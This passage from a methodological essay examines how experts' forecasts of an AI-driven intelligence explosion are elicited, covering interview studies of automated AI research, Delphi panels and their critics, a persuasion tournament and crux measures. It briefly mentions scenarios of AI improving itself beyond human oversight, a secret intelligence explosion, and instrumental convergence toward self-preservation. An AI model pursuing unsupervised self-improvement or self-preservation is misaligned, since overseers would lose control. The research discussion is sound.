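2. If that happens, what is the chance that within five more years these systems double the speed of AI progress at least three times?
3. If that happens too, what is the chance that world output doubles in less than five years at some point in the following decade?

The editor would still have to say how to measure AI progress, but it would be obvious if a contributor left out a step. Suppose one contributor answers 90, 60 and 30 per cent, and another answers 20, 90 and 90. Multiplying gives each a 16 per cent chance of the whole sequence, so they would appear to agree in a survey that asked only about the final outcome. But the first expects capable AI and thinks the economy will absorb it slowly, while the second doubts that it will arrive by 2045 but expects an explosion if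 it does. Their essays should then concentrate on the steps where their numbers differ most.

In his comment for the 1998 collection, Porter had similarly suggested turning every assumption that separates one scenario from another into a question and arranging the answers in a grid. He pointed out that each empty cell would be a kind of future that nobody had yet thought through.

The free essay is still worth keeping, because a form written by Hanson probably would not have included Chislenko's observation about which trends people choose to watch, or Yudkowsky's distinction between tuning a program and redesigning it. An editor should also let authors answer their critics, publish the names of everyone invited (as Hanson did), and save any editorial opinion for the end.

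Finally, contributors should say what would change their minds. Vinge came close to doing this when he wrote that he would bet that AI would fail if people kept building large systems with conventional software engineering. If the most powerful systems began to depend on unpredictable methods more like biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe those systems in animal terms. Another sign would be lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries.

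These signs are useful because they could have counted against Vinge's view. But he didn't say how much either would change his estimate, or how anyone would recognise them. Developers now train their most powerful AI systems on data instead of writing all the rules, which sounds like the biological approach he had in mind. However, the engineers who build these systems still call much of their work software engineering.

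## What do interviews with AI researchers add?

An interviewer could have asked Vinge on the spot how far each of his signs would move his estimate.

Most research interviews with experts are semi-structured. The interviewer raises the same topics with everyone, which makes the answers easier to compare, but people reply in their own words and the interviewer can follow up. If a professor says AI will never do "real" research, the interviewer can ask for an example.

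Three recent studies used this method to ask about the central step in Good's argument, in which AI systems take over AI research and development (AI R&D). The studies covered only 38 people in total, so they are a poor guide to how common each opinion is, but they are much better at showing why people hold it.

### How Field chose his 25 researchers

Severin Field conducted the largest study, which he summarises in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026). In August and September 2025 he interviewed nine academics, seven researchers at leading AI companies, four people who had left such companies, three from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits.

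He had invited 182 people, so about one in seven took part. He found them partly through a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the work, and partly by asking each interviewee for the names of others who had thought deeply about the subject or might see it differently. He also looked for contrarians. Even so, someone who considers self-improving AI a fantasy is less likely to know people in that programme and, as with the surveys, may be less likely to reply.

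Field's 14 core questions included whether people expected an intelligence explosion. He defined this as AI quickly developing more advanced AI, which then does the same "even faster and better than the last time", until capabilities grow explosively "beyond our comprehension". Past a certain point, the process would continue without human help.

That definition contains at least three claims: that the loop speeds up, that people stop understanding the results, and that they are no longer needed. Someone could accept the first and reject the others. The interviewer allowed for this by asking which parts people doubted, which a survey with a single box for a probability can't do. But just before that question, he had asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from doing research under human direction to improving itself faster than people can follow, within one year. He described the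 scenario to anyone who hadn't read it, so everyone had a very dramatic version of the explosion in mind when they said whether they expected one.

### From a remark to a number

Field used the label "meta risk" for the worry that automating AI research would make every other danger from AI worse. He applied it to one interviewee's remark that automated AI research "just speeds up other threat models" (accounts of how some harm could come about, such as AI helping someone to build a weapon). He also applied it when another interviewee called automated AI research "kind of like a superset worry". He used the label in 18 of the 25 transcripts.

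Researchers call this process qualitative coding and the labels codes. They can choose the codes in advance or, as Field did, develop them while reading the transcripts.

The other seven people didn't necessarily disagree, since they may just not have mentioned it. But his script included a question about whether automated AI research might significantly amplify other risks, which suggested the answer that 18 people gave. Their answers would be stronger evidence if he had asked only "Does anything about this worry you?"

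Coding also depends on the coder. Usually a second person labels the same transcripts independently. Suppose two coders each give the meta-risk label to 18 of the 25 transcripts and agree on 21 of them. That is 84 per cent agreement, but two people who handed out 18 labels at random would already agree on about 60 per cent. The standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

(0.84 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.6

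A kappa of 1 means that coders agreed perfectly, and a kappa of 0 means that they agreed no more than expected by chance. Field developed his codes alone, so he had no kappa to report.

Small differences in judgement show up in the results. In one place the study counts one participant who didn't accept that AI could improve itself autonomously, and in another it counts two who clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Field writes in his later summary that the interviewees "do not disagree" about whether it is possible.

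For some questions he used an AI system to help code the interviews. In one prompt, he told it to find every passage about whether companies would release AI that is good at AI research or keep it for themselves. It then had to put the participant into one of four categories (no clear position, internal use, uncertain, public release), copy out the supporting quotations, and state how explicit they were. Of the twenty people whose positions were clear enough to count, ten expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The quotations make it easy to check the labels the system assigned, but they don't help find passages it missed.

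### A shared path, and then a split

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but 16 expressed doubt at some point about the feedback loop, so at least 11 did both. They thought an intelligence explosion was worth worrying about without being convinced that it would happen, so the figure of 20 measures concern and isn't a forecast.

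The interviewees agreed more about the early stages, and seventeen of them described roughly the same path. At first, AI tools speed up programming while people check the work. Then AI systems handle whole parts of a research project while people set the direction. Finally, the systems run complete cycles of research on their own, and companies have a reason to remove the remaining people, who slow the work down.

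After that point the predictions diverged. Of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question, 12 thought that scaling up existing methods would be enough for AI to match human AI researchers. They and other optimists gave several reasons:

- Much of AI research is programming, so a system that is excellent at programming is already most of the way there.
- Improving a model is largely a search through a huge number of design choices, which computers can do if they have enough processing power.
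- Once a model can reliably judge its own answers, progress no longer has to wait for people.
- Earlier arguments that AI was about to stall turned out to be wrong.

The doubters mostly pointed to things that better programming wouldn't fix:

- Experiments need computing power, which is limited (11 interviews mentioned this).
- Good training data may run out, or set a ceiling on how far a system can improve itself (five interviews).
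- AI may need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or "taste", the ability to sense which research is worth doing.
- Nobody can collect many examples of revolutionary ideas for AI to learn from, or check at the time whether a new idea is one of them.

Fifteen people, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that producing ideas was easy and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

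A simple calculation shows why that could matter so much. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good. It approves eight of the good ones, but also a fifth of the bad ones. It then has to test 206 ideas to find eight that work, or about 26 experiments per success. If it approved only one bad idea in 50, it would need between three and four experiments per success. Poor judgement therefore makes the shortage of computing power much worse, so the two objections are related.

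### Companies and universities

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. As a group, they were also more sceptical of explosive growth.

Field reports three explanations that interviewees gave for this. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they see new systems early and watch them exceed expectations. The companies also answer to investors, which gives them a strong incentive to exaggerate.

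The first and third explanations are reasons to give company researchers' views less weight, and the second is a reason to give them more. The interviews can't show how much each contributes. But Field promised the interviewees anonymity, so none of them could personally impress an investor by sounding confident. That makes deliberate hype less likely, though it doesn't reduce the bias of people who sincerely believe what their employer needs them to believe.

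Later events also suggest that hype is not the whole explanation. By August 2026, according to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They also asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace. The claim flatters the companies, but asking for a way to slow progress is unlikely to attract money.

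Academics face their own pressures. Interviewees described a culture shaped by decades of broken promises about AI, in which reviewers reward criticism. One said that a researcher who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If such derision is common, some academics may keep quiet about the subject or never give it much thought.

The divide is also far from complete. One professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one company researcher thought people wrongly imagined self-improvement as something that would suddenly start working one day.

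With so few people in each group, chance could produce quite a large gap. Suppose that six of the seven company researchers (86 per cent) saw a clear path, compared with four of the nine academics (44 per cent). If someone distributed those ten positive answers at random among the 16 people, the company researchers would get at least six of them about one time in eight.

Other studies only partly support the divide. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI professionals, about two-thirds of them academics, and reports little consensus within or between groups on when to deploy AGI. But that question is about preferences, and people who want different dates could still expect the same one. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median employee of an AI company and the median academic economist both forecast American economic growth of 2.5 per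 cent a year, which is slightly above the usual projections but far from explosive. Economists may well differ from academics who study AI, and a median can hide a minority who expect extreme outcomes.

Some well-known academics now work on the question alongside people from the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was written by, among others, the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song, together with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

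Researchers can collect reasons from many more people in writing than in interviews. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words that members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel wrote to explain their forecasts. They found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Researchers can easily miss that uncertainty if they sort everyone they interview into believers and sceptics.

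### What would automation do to a researcher's day?

The two smaller studies are older, but their questions are more specific. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) reports one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers, whom he found through their publications, his professional contacts and referrals. He asked them to describe their work before asking how AI might affect it over the next five years.

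The researchers gave similar descriptions of their work, saying that choosing what to investigate is vital but takes relatively little time, while writing and debugging code takes a great deal. All eight expected coding and debugging to be easier for AI than forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

The researchers disagreed about how much AI would automate research. The two most optimistic expected AI agents to write the code and run the experiments from a description in plain English. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The other two expected only a modest effect, and one of them called a 20 to 50 per cent gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit.

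Owen then described two tasks, running a well-defined experiment and fixing a difficult bug, and asked what would change if AI could do them without help. Six of the eight thought this would automate a substantial part of their work, and one put that part at 60 per cent of his time. If AI did that part instantly and nothing else held him up, he would finish his work in 40 per cent of the time, which is 2.5 times as fast.

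The two pessimists thought that even an AI system that could do these tasks wouldn't speed up research much. One argued that in original work, researchers need to write the code themselves, because when something goes wrong later they have to remember all the decisions they made. So the pessimists could have expected the same progress in AI as everyone else and disagreed only about how useful it would be. A survey that asked when AI will be able to run experiments would not have revealed this disagreement.

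The participants named five weaknesses that AI would have to overcome: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long material, deep reasoning and novelty. Four participants raised reliability. If an AI agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, and checking may take as long as doing the work.

These interviews are from 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then. In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Clark concluded from public information that "all the pieces are in place" for automating the engineering side of AI development, though he was less certain about creative ideas.

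### Nine hundred times the labour

The third study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), assumes that AI can do the work and examines what would happen then. Jared Leibowich and colleagues interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked the interviewees to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much mental work. The computing power available for experiments would keep growing only at its usual rate.

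Each researcher then estimated how long it would take to make the progress that would normally take a certain number of years.

| Researcher | Normal progress and time needed | Speed compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 times; 2 to 2.5 times; 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times; 2.5 to 3.3 times |
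| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times; 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises this as 2 to 20 times faster, with a lot of uncertainty. The researchers also disagreed about how the pace would change over time. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, as Hanson would if the easy improvements ran out. Researchers 1 and 5 expected progress to keep speeding up, which is closer to Good's explosion. Two of the five gave reasons that may explain the difference, though the published account doesn't link them to the numbered estimates. One thought that once the company had used up the readily available advances, better algorithms would bring diminishing returns unless computing power grew to match. Another expected progress to speed up because a paradigm shift similar to the discovery of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) would probably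 happen within three to ten years. That would encourage exploratory research, which abundant AI labour could do much faster.

Even the highest estimate is far below 900, because most of the five thought that limited computing power would hold research back. The interviewers made this answer likely by describing a scenario with many times more labour but the same computing power, and then asking about bottlenecks. But three of Owen's eight participants and 11 of Field's 25 also raised the problem, although neither study framed the question that way.

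If a fraction *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI can't shorten that part, then

maximum speed-up = 1 / *w*

If a project spends 40 per cent of its time waiting, speeding up the rest of the work can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. To become 20 times as fast, it would have to cut the waiting to at most 5 per cent of the project's original total time. The researchers disagreed strongly about whether AI could cut the waiting that much by running smaller experiments. Researcher 1 thought smaller experiments would make the experimental part of a project only 5 per cent faster, while Researcher 3 thought they would make it ten times as fast.

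The sceptical case is that some methods work only at a large scale. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback might not improve a small early model such as GPT-2, even though it works well on GPT-3. If so, someone who tested it on the small model would have rejected a very good idea. Researchers could now check how often small experiments correctly predict the results of large ones.

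All five interviewees came from the study team's own professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The scenario also makes AI research easier than it would be in reality, because the company gets complete automation at once and free computing power to run all the copies. But it makes research harder by limiting the copies to the abilities of the people they replace. Several interviewees pointed out that a real company wouldn't stop at human-level AI and would use each improved system to build the next. The estimates in the table may leave out much of this effect.

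## Do experts agree more after they exchange arguments?

Forethought's interviewees disagreed strongly about how much time smaller experiments could save, but none of them had to respond to the others' arguments. If they had compared their reasons, they might have disagreed less.

The oldest organised way to make experts respond to one another is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the early 1950s. Khodyakov (2023) writes that it was meant to produce a reliable expert consensus where no hard evidence existed. It usually works like this:

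1. An organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, and they answer it alone.
2. The organiser works out the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and sends both to everyone.
3. Experts whose answers lie outside that range either change them or explain why they disagree.
4. The organiser passes on the explanations without names, and everyone answers again.

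The last two steps can be repeated until the answers stop changing. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most of RAND's experiments, the answers started far apart and moved closer together with every round.

The anonymity is meant to avoid the worst problems of committees. People in a meeting may follow the best speaker or the most senior person, and they dislike giving up an opinion they have just defended in public.

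### RAND's forecasts of 1964

The best-known early Delphi study included questions about intelligent machines. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) set up six panels on subjects such as automation, scientific breakthroughs, space and war. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart, and an average of about 15 people per panel answered each one.

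On the science panel, for example, members first suggested inventions that the world needed and might get within 50 years. In the second questionnaire they estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member thought it had an even chance of arriving. The third questionnaire described how far the panel agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. The fourth included those reasons.

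The table follows two of the science panel's forecasts and one of the automation panel's. Each date is the median answer, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Event | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical correction of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widely accepted drugs for changing personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
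| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | (upper end "never") | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

Across all the repeated questions on four of the panels, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. A range of 16 years, for example, would shrink to 10.

But the exchange of arguments may not be what narrowed the range of answers. Before the last round on personality drugs, the panel read the minority's case that research had barely begun and that hostile public reactions would cause delays. The median then moved 17 years earlier. Gordon and Helmer also reworded many of the questions between rounds. The original IQ question was vaguer than the final version, which explained that the machine only had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Some people left the panels between rounds and others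 joined. Any of these changes could have narrowed the range even if no one was persuaded.

Some disagreement remained after the last round. Both the science and automation panels estimated when a direct link between brain and computer would extend human intelligence, which is one of Vinge's routes to the singularity. The automation panel's median was 2010, but the middle half of its answers ranged from 1985 to 2600. The middle half of the science panel's answers ranged from 1990 to "never".

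### What happened to the forecasts

The automation panel did well on some fairly narrow tasks. Gordon and Helmer listed its forecasts by date, so an item's neighbours show roughly when the panel expected it, even where only a chart gave the exact year. The panel expected electronic credit checks between shops and banks, and computer searches of legal information, to arrive between 1974 and 1979. Both were in commercial use by the end of the 1970s.

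Its forecasts were much too early for tasks that need a general understanding of language or the world. It predicted automatic translation with correct grammar in the same five years, but translation programs remained clumsy for decades. It also predicted that automation would displace a quarter of the workforce from office and service jobs by then, which didn't happen.

The IQ question is the closest to the modern idea of AGI. No machine could score above 150 in 1990 or in 2000. Current AI systems can read such questions, including the diagrams. It is hard to say which system first scored above 150 on merit, because published tests and their answers end up in training data. The median forecast was therefore wrong by about 30 years.

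The last round brought the panel much closer to agreement but made this forecast less accurate. In the third questionnaire, a quarter of the panel did not expect the machine until after 2025. One round later, three-quarters expected it by 2000. The people who had been roughly right had either changed their minds or stopped replying.

This is only one question, and the method also had successes. The panel's date of 2000 for correcting hereditary defects was very good. That year, doctors in France reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of children born without working ones. The answers had converged on that question too, so convergence alone is a poor guide to whether a group is right.

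### Sackman and the light in the dark room

Harold Sackman thought the convergence was mostly an illusion. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, he called Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He gave his fullest account in *Delphi Critique* (1975), for which he examined about 150 studies.

Sackman distinguished authentic consensus, in which people have learned from one another's information and objections, from specious consensus, in which they have merely moved towards the group's answer. He thought Delphi encouraged specious consensus because participants see the median and have to do extra work if they disagree with it. Someone near the median can repeat her answer and be finished, while someone far from it has to write an explanation and may face another tedious round.

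To show how easily specious consensus can arise, Sackman described an experiment from the 1930s by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People sat in a completely dark room and looked at a point of light. The light was fixed but seemed to drift, and Sherif asked them how far it had moved. When people heard one another's estimates, their answers soon converged, even though the light hadn't moved and nobody had any knowledge to share.

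Sackman found it startling that Delphi panels also tend to converge within three or four rounds. That similarity proves little, because people could learn from good arguments just as quickly. His better evidence came from Dalkey, who helped develop Delphi. In experiments with factual questions that an almanac could answer, Dalkey had found that people agreed as much when they were sent only the median as when they were also sent the reasons. If so, the arguments weren't needed to explain the agreement.

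Moving towards the median can still be sensible. If fourteen other well-informed people all expect something decades sooner than you do, that is some evidence that you have missed something, even if they give no reasons. But the group as a whole doesn't learn anything this way. Suppose five experts give 2030, 2035, 2050, 2080 and 2120, and after seeing the median each moves halfway towards it. Their answers are now 2040, 2042.5, 2050, 2065 and 2085. The forecast looks twice as precise because the spread has fallen from 90 years to 45, but the median is still 2050.

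Researchers could separate the effects of argument and pressure by randomly dividing experts into four groups. Everyone would answer twice, and before the second answer one group would see nothing new, another would see the median, another the reasons, and the last both. Researchers could also show some people a false median. If people followed it as readily as the true one, they would be responding to the number itself. Dalkey's comparison covers part of this design, but he used questions whose answers someone could look up. Nobody can check a date for the singularity yet, so it is more like Sherif's light.

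### In defence of Delphi

Gordon and Helmer had anticipated several of these criticisms. They admitted that the feedback exerts "anonymous social pressure", but considered this milder than the pressure in a meeting. They also argued that an unusual opinion loses out only if its supporter can't justify it to the others. But they conceded that in their own study they had not pressed the minority hard enough for reasons or given the others enough opportunity to criticise those reasons.

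Experiments comparing Delphi panels with face-to-face meetings have had mixed results. Sackman describes one by Robert Campbell, who found that Delphi panels forecast sixteen economic indicators more accurately than groups that met in person. But Campbell's groups had no chair and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, so they weren't good examples of a meeting. Another researcher asked people to estimate the work needed for a complicated piece of software, and the groups that met did substantially better.

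Joseph Coates, who reviewed Sackman's report in 1975, defended Delphi on different grounds. He thought Sackman had judged it as a scientific instrument when its real value was in helping people deliberate. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper, similarly argues for judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty.

A Delphi round does some good if it removes disagreement caused by a badly worded question or an overlooked fact, but it does harm if it hides that nobody knows the answer.

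Delphi's users still describe its purpose differently. Khodyakov gives the goal as "exploring the existence of consensus", which a panel can do without finding any. But *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that helps develop a consensus, which people then use as a form of evidence. People now use Delphi more in medicine than in any other field.

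Around 1970 Murray Turoff, another early user of Delphi, designed a variant that does not aim for consensus. In his "policy Delphi", the organiser recruits people who disagree and tries to bring out the strongest case for each side. Participants rate each proposal's desirability and feasibility separately, and rate the importance and validity of the claims behind it. If participants split into two camps, the organiser asks both to explain their ratings and reports the disagreement as a finding.

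A policy Delphi would suit the singularity well, although it would not produce a date. An ordinary Delphi panel whose members expect an intelligence explosion either in the 2030s or never might end up with a median of 2070, a date none of them believes in. A policy Delphi would keep both views and look for the claim that divides the panel, such as whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from speeding up its own development.

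### Five minutes of reading

A simpler way to avoid social pressure is to give people an argument without telling them what anyone else thinks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey of 111 AI professionals, included such an experiment. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, read a short, randomly assigned text, and then rated the statements again.

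Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: one by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, an ordinary magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, served as a control because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

People disagreed enough at the start that many could have changed their minds. At that point, 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 per cent thought that existing methods could produce it. Academics gave the first statement an average rating of 3.2, compared with 1.9 among AI safety researchers.

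Afterwards, people seemed slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The alarming texts had about the same effect as the magazine article.

This experiment assigned texts at random, included a control text and showed participants no group median, so it could have shown that an argument changed people's minds without social pressure. But it was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average changes for two texts would have to differ by about 0.4 points to be statistically significant. That is a large difference to expect on a five-point scale after less than five minutes of reading.

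The survey also found that people who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of their scepticism. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation) were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. It could also arise because worried people are more likely to read about safety.

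Readers couldn't question the writers, either. One participant complained that Aschenbrenner's prediction of huge improvements within a few years resembled Kurzweil's habit of expecting human-level intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as a brain has neurons. Aschenbrenner might have had a good answer, but the participant couldn't ask him.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave participants far more time and let them respond to each other's arguments. It brought together between 80 and 100 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers, and about 100 superforecasters. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interview the institute's research director about the tournament in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

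The tournament had four stages. Everyone first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these teams so that the two groups had to engage with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

The organisers asked for reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and participants wrote more than five million words. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The prizes rewarded people for helping their teammates think, although teammates can also find a wrong argument useful.

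The main AI question was about extinction, which is a different event from the singularity, but people's answers depend partly on how capable they expect AI to become and how soon. This is how the forecasts for AI causing human extinction by 2100 changed:

| | Alone, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' figures fell by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. But the experts' figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger considers persuasion "largely a wash". The groups also converged very little on the shorter-term questions.

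The direction of the changes is also odd. If each group had learned from the other, the superforecasters should have become more worried. Instead both groups became less worried, and the gap closed only because the experts, who started out more worried, changed their views more.

The experts may have heard good arguments for lower numbers. They may also have moved towards the majority view, since the superforecasters alone probably outnumbered the AI specialists. Or they may have responded to the news, since Karger points out that people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. News may also have affected the war panel in RAND's 1964 study. Its members became more optimistic between June 1963 and January 1964, and Gordon and Helmer suspected that events in those months were the cause.

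The tournament can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same period without talking to anyone. The change in the experts' forecasts is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes that people answer independently, and the experts had spent weeks trying to influence one another.

Karger read the discussions as they happened, and his description helps to explain why so few people changed their forecasts. In some exchanges, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates, and a superforecaster would answer that this was just one philosopher's opinion. They could repeat this indefinitely, because neither had offered any evidence. In more productive exchanges, one person pointed out a specific fact that the other had forgotten, and the other changed their forecast. That is authentic consensus in Sackman's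 sense, but Karger's examples are anecdotes, and nobody has reported how much of the overall change in forecasts came from such exchanges.

The format may also have been too loose. Participants typed on an online platform, they didn't have to spend a set number of hours on a disagreement, and no moderator helped two opponents find its source. The institute tried a more structured version with a smaller group in 2023 and again saw very little convergence.

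Karger also suggested that people whose estimates of a risk differ tenfold might still support the same policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, so perhaps organisers should look for agreement about what to do.

### Writing the agreement down together

Two groups of writers known for opposing views on AI tried something similar in November 2025, when they published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a year. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

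The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accepted that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, and that the world would not stay normal if strong AGI were developed and deployed soon. They expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks before long, while perhaps still failing at mundane tasks. They also agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem, that AI companies should be more open about their work, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, so governments should watch for one.

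They still disagreed about what will probably happen. The *AI 2027* side expected AI to transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expected slower change, because people and institutions take time to adopt and adapt to new technology.

To write together, the two sides had to be willing to approve the same sentences, which forced them to state that much of the argument depends on whether and when anyone builds strong AGI. Their separate essays had made it easy to think that one side believed in radical change and the other considered it impossible. Hanson had wanted this kind of clarification from the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas.

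However, the essay is not evidence that either side persuaded the other. The writers chose to write about common ground, and they may have agreed on these points all along. Because they all had to sign the same text, they also had a reason to choose words that both sides could accept. For instance, both sides agreed that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, but someone could sign that statement whether they put the chance of its arriving at 2 per cent or 70 per cent. If each writer had put a probability next to every shared sentence, readers could have seen which agreements were real.

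## Which earlier events would change experts' minds?

Both sides in the *Asterisk* essay agreed that a lot depends on whether and when anyone builds strong AGI. Someone who has to plan now can't wait to find out, so she needs an earlier event that would show which side is more likely to be right.

A question about an earlier event is called a crux for a person if its answer would substantially change her forecast on the main question. An interviewer can check this by asking her for conditional forecasts, which are the chances she would give the main event if she knew the earlier event would happen and if she knew it wouldn't.

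An expert may change her forecast because of what an event reveals, rather than what it causes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of a government that passes new rules for AI. The rules might make AI safer, but the government might have passed them only because AI had become alarming. So an expert could approve of the rules and still become more worried on hearing about them.

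### One crux and two people

Suppose two forecasters, Alma and Bruno, disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen by 2050. A possible crux is whether, by 2030, an AI system will complete a major research project at a leading laboratory without human help.

| | Alma | Bruno | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crux event | 30% | 10% | |
| Chance of an explosion, today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
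| If the crux event happens | 35% | 4% | 31 points |
| If it doesn't | 13.6% | 0.7% | 12.9 points |

The interviewer needs to ask each of them for only the first three numbers and can then calculate the fourth, using the same weighted average as for proxy questions. For Alma, 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 13.6 is 20.

If an interviewer asks for all four numbers, they may be inconsistent. The forum post *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* treats this as useful. In its example, an expert first gives an event a 10 per cent chance, but after she thinks about a related event, her new answers imply a 13 per cent chance of the first. She has learned something about her own opinion without any new event taking place.

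If the AI system completed its project, Alma and Bruno would both become more confident of an explosion, but the gap between them would grow from 19 points to 31. If 2030 passed without such a project, both would become less confident, and the gap would shrink to about 13.

### Measuring how much a question matters

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures to compare possible cruxes. The first, value of information, is about one person. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

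KL(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero if the two are the same and grows as they move apart. Let *U* be the main event (the institute calls it the "ultimate question") and *C* the crux event. Then

value of information = P(C) · KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) · KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

In words, it is the average of how much her forecast would change if the event happened and how much it would change if it didn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. With base-10 logarithms, the crux is worth 0.0122 to Alma and 0.0014 to Bruno.

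That comparison is unfair to Bruno, who has little left to learn because he is already almost sure of his answer. Finding out for certain whether the explosion would happen would be worth only 0.024 to him, compared with 0.217 to Alma. The institute therefore also reports each value as a percentage of that person's maximum. By this measure, the crux scores about 5.6 per cent for both.

Because of the weighting, a shocking event can have a low value of information if the forecaster thinks it is very unlikely. The institute calls such events "red flags". They are worth watching for, but they usually don't happen, and then nobody learns much.

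The second measure, value of discrimination, is about a pair of people. If one gives the main event a probability *a* and the other *b*, their disagreement is KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), which simplifies to

D(a, b) = (a − b) · log( [a/(1 − a)] / [b/(1 − b)] )

The value of discrimination is the disagreement today minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer to the crux:

value of discrimination = D(today) − [ p · D(if C) + (1 − p) · D(if not C) ]

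Alma and Bruno also disagree about *p*, the chance of the crux event, so the institute combines their figures by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Alma's odds are 3 to 7 and Bruno's are 1 to 9, so the combined chance is about 18 per cent.

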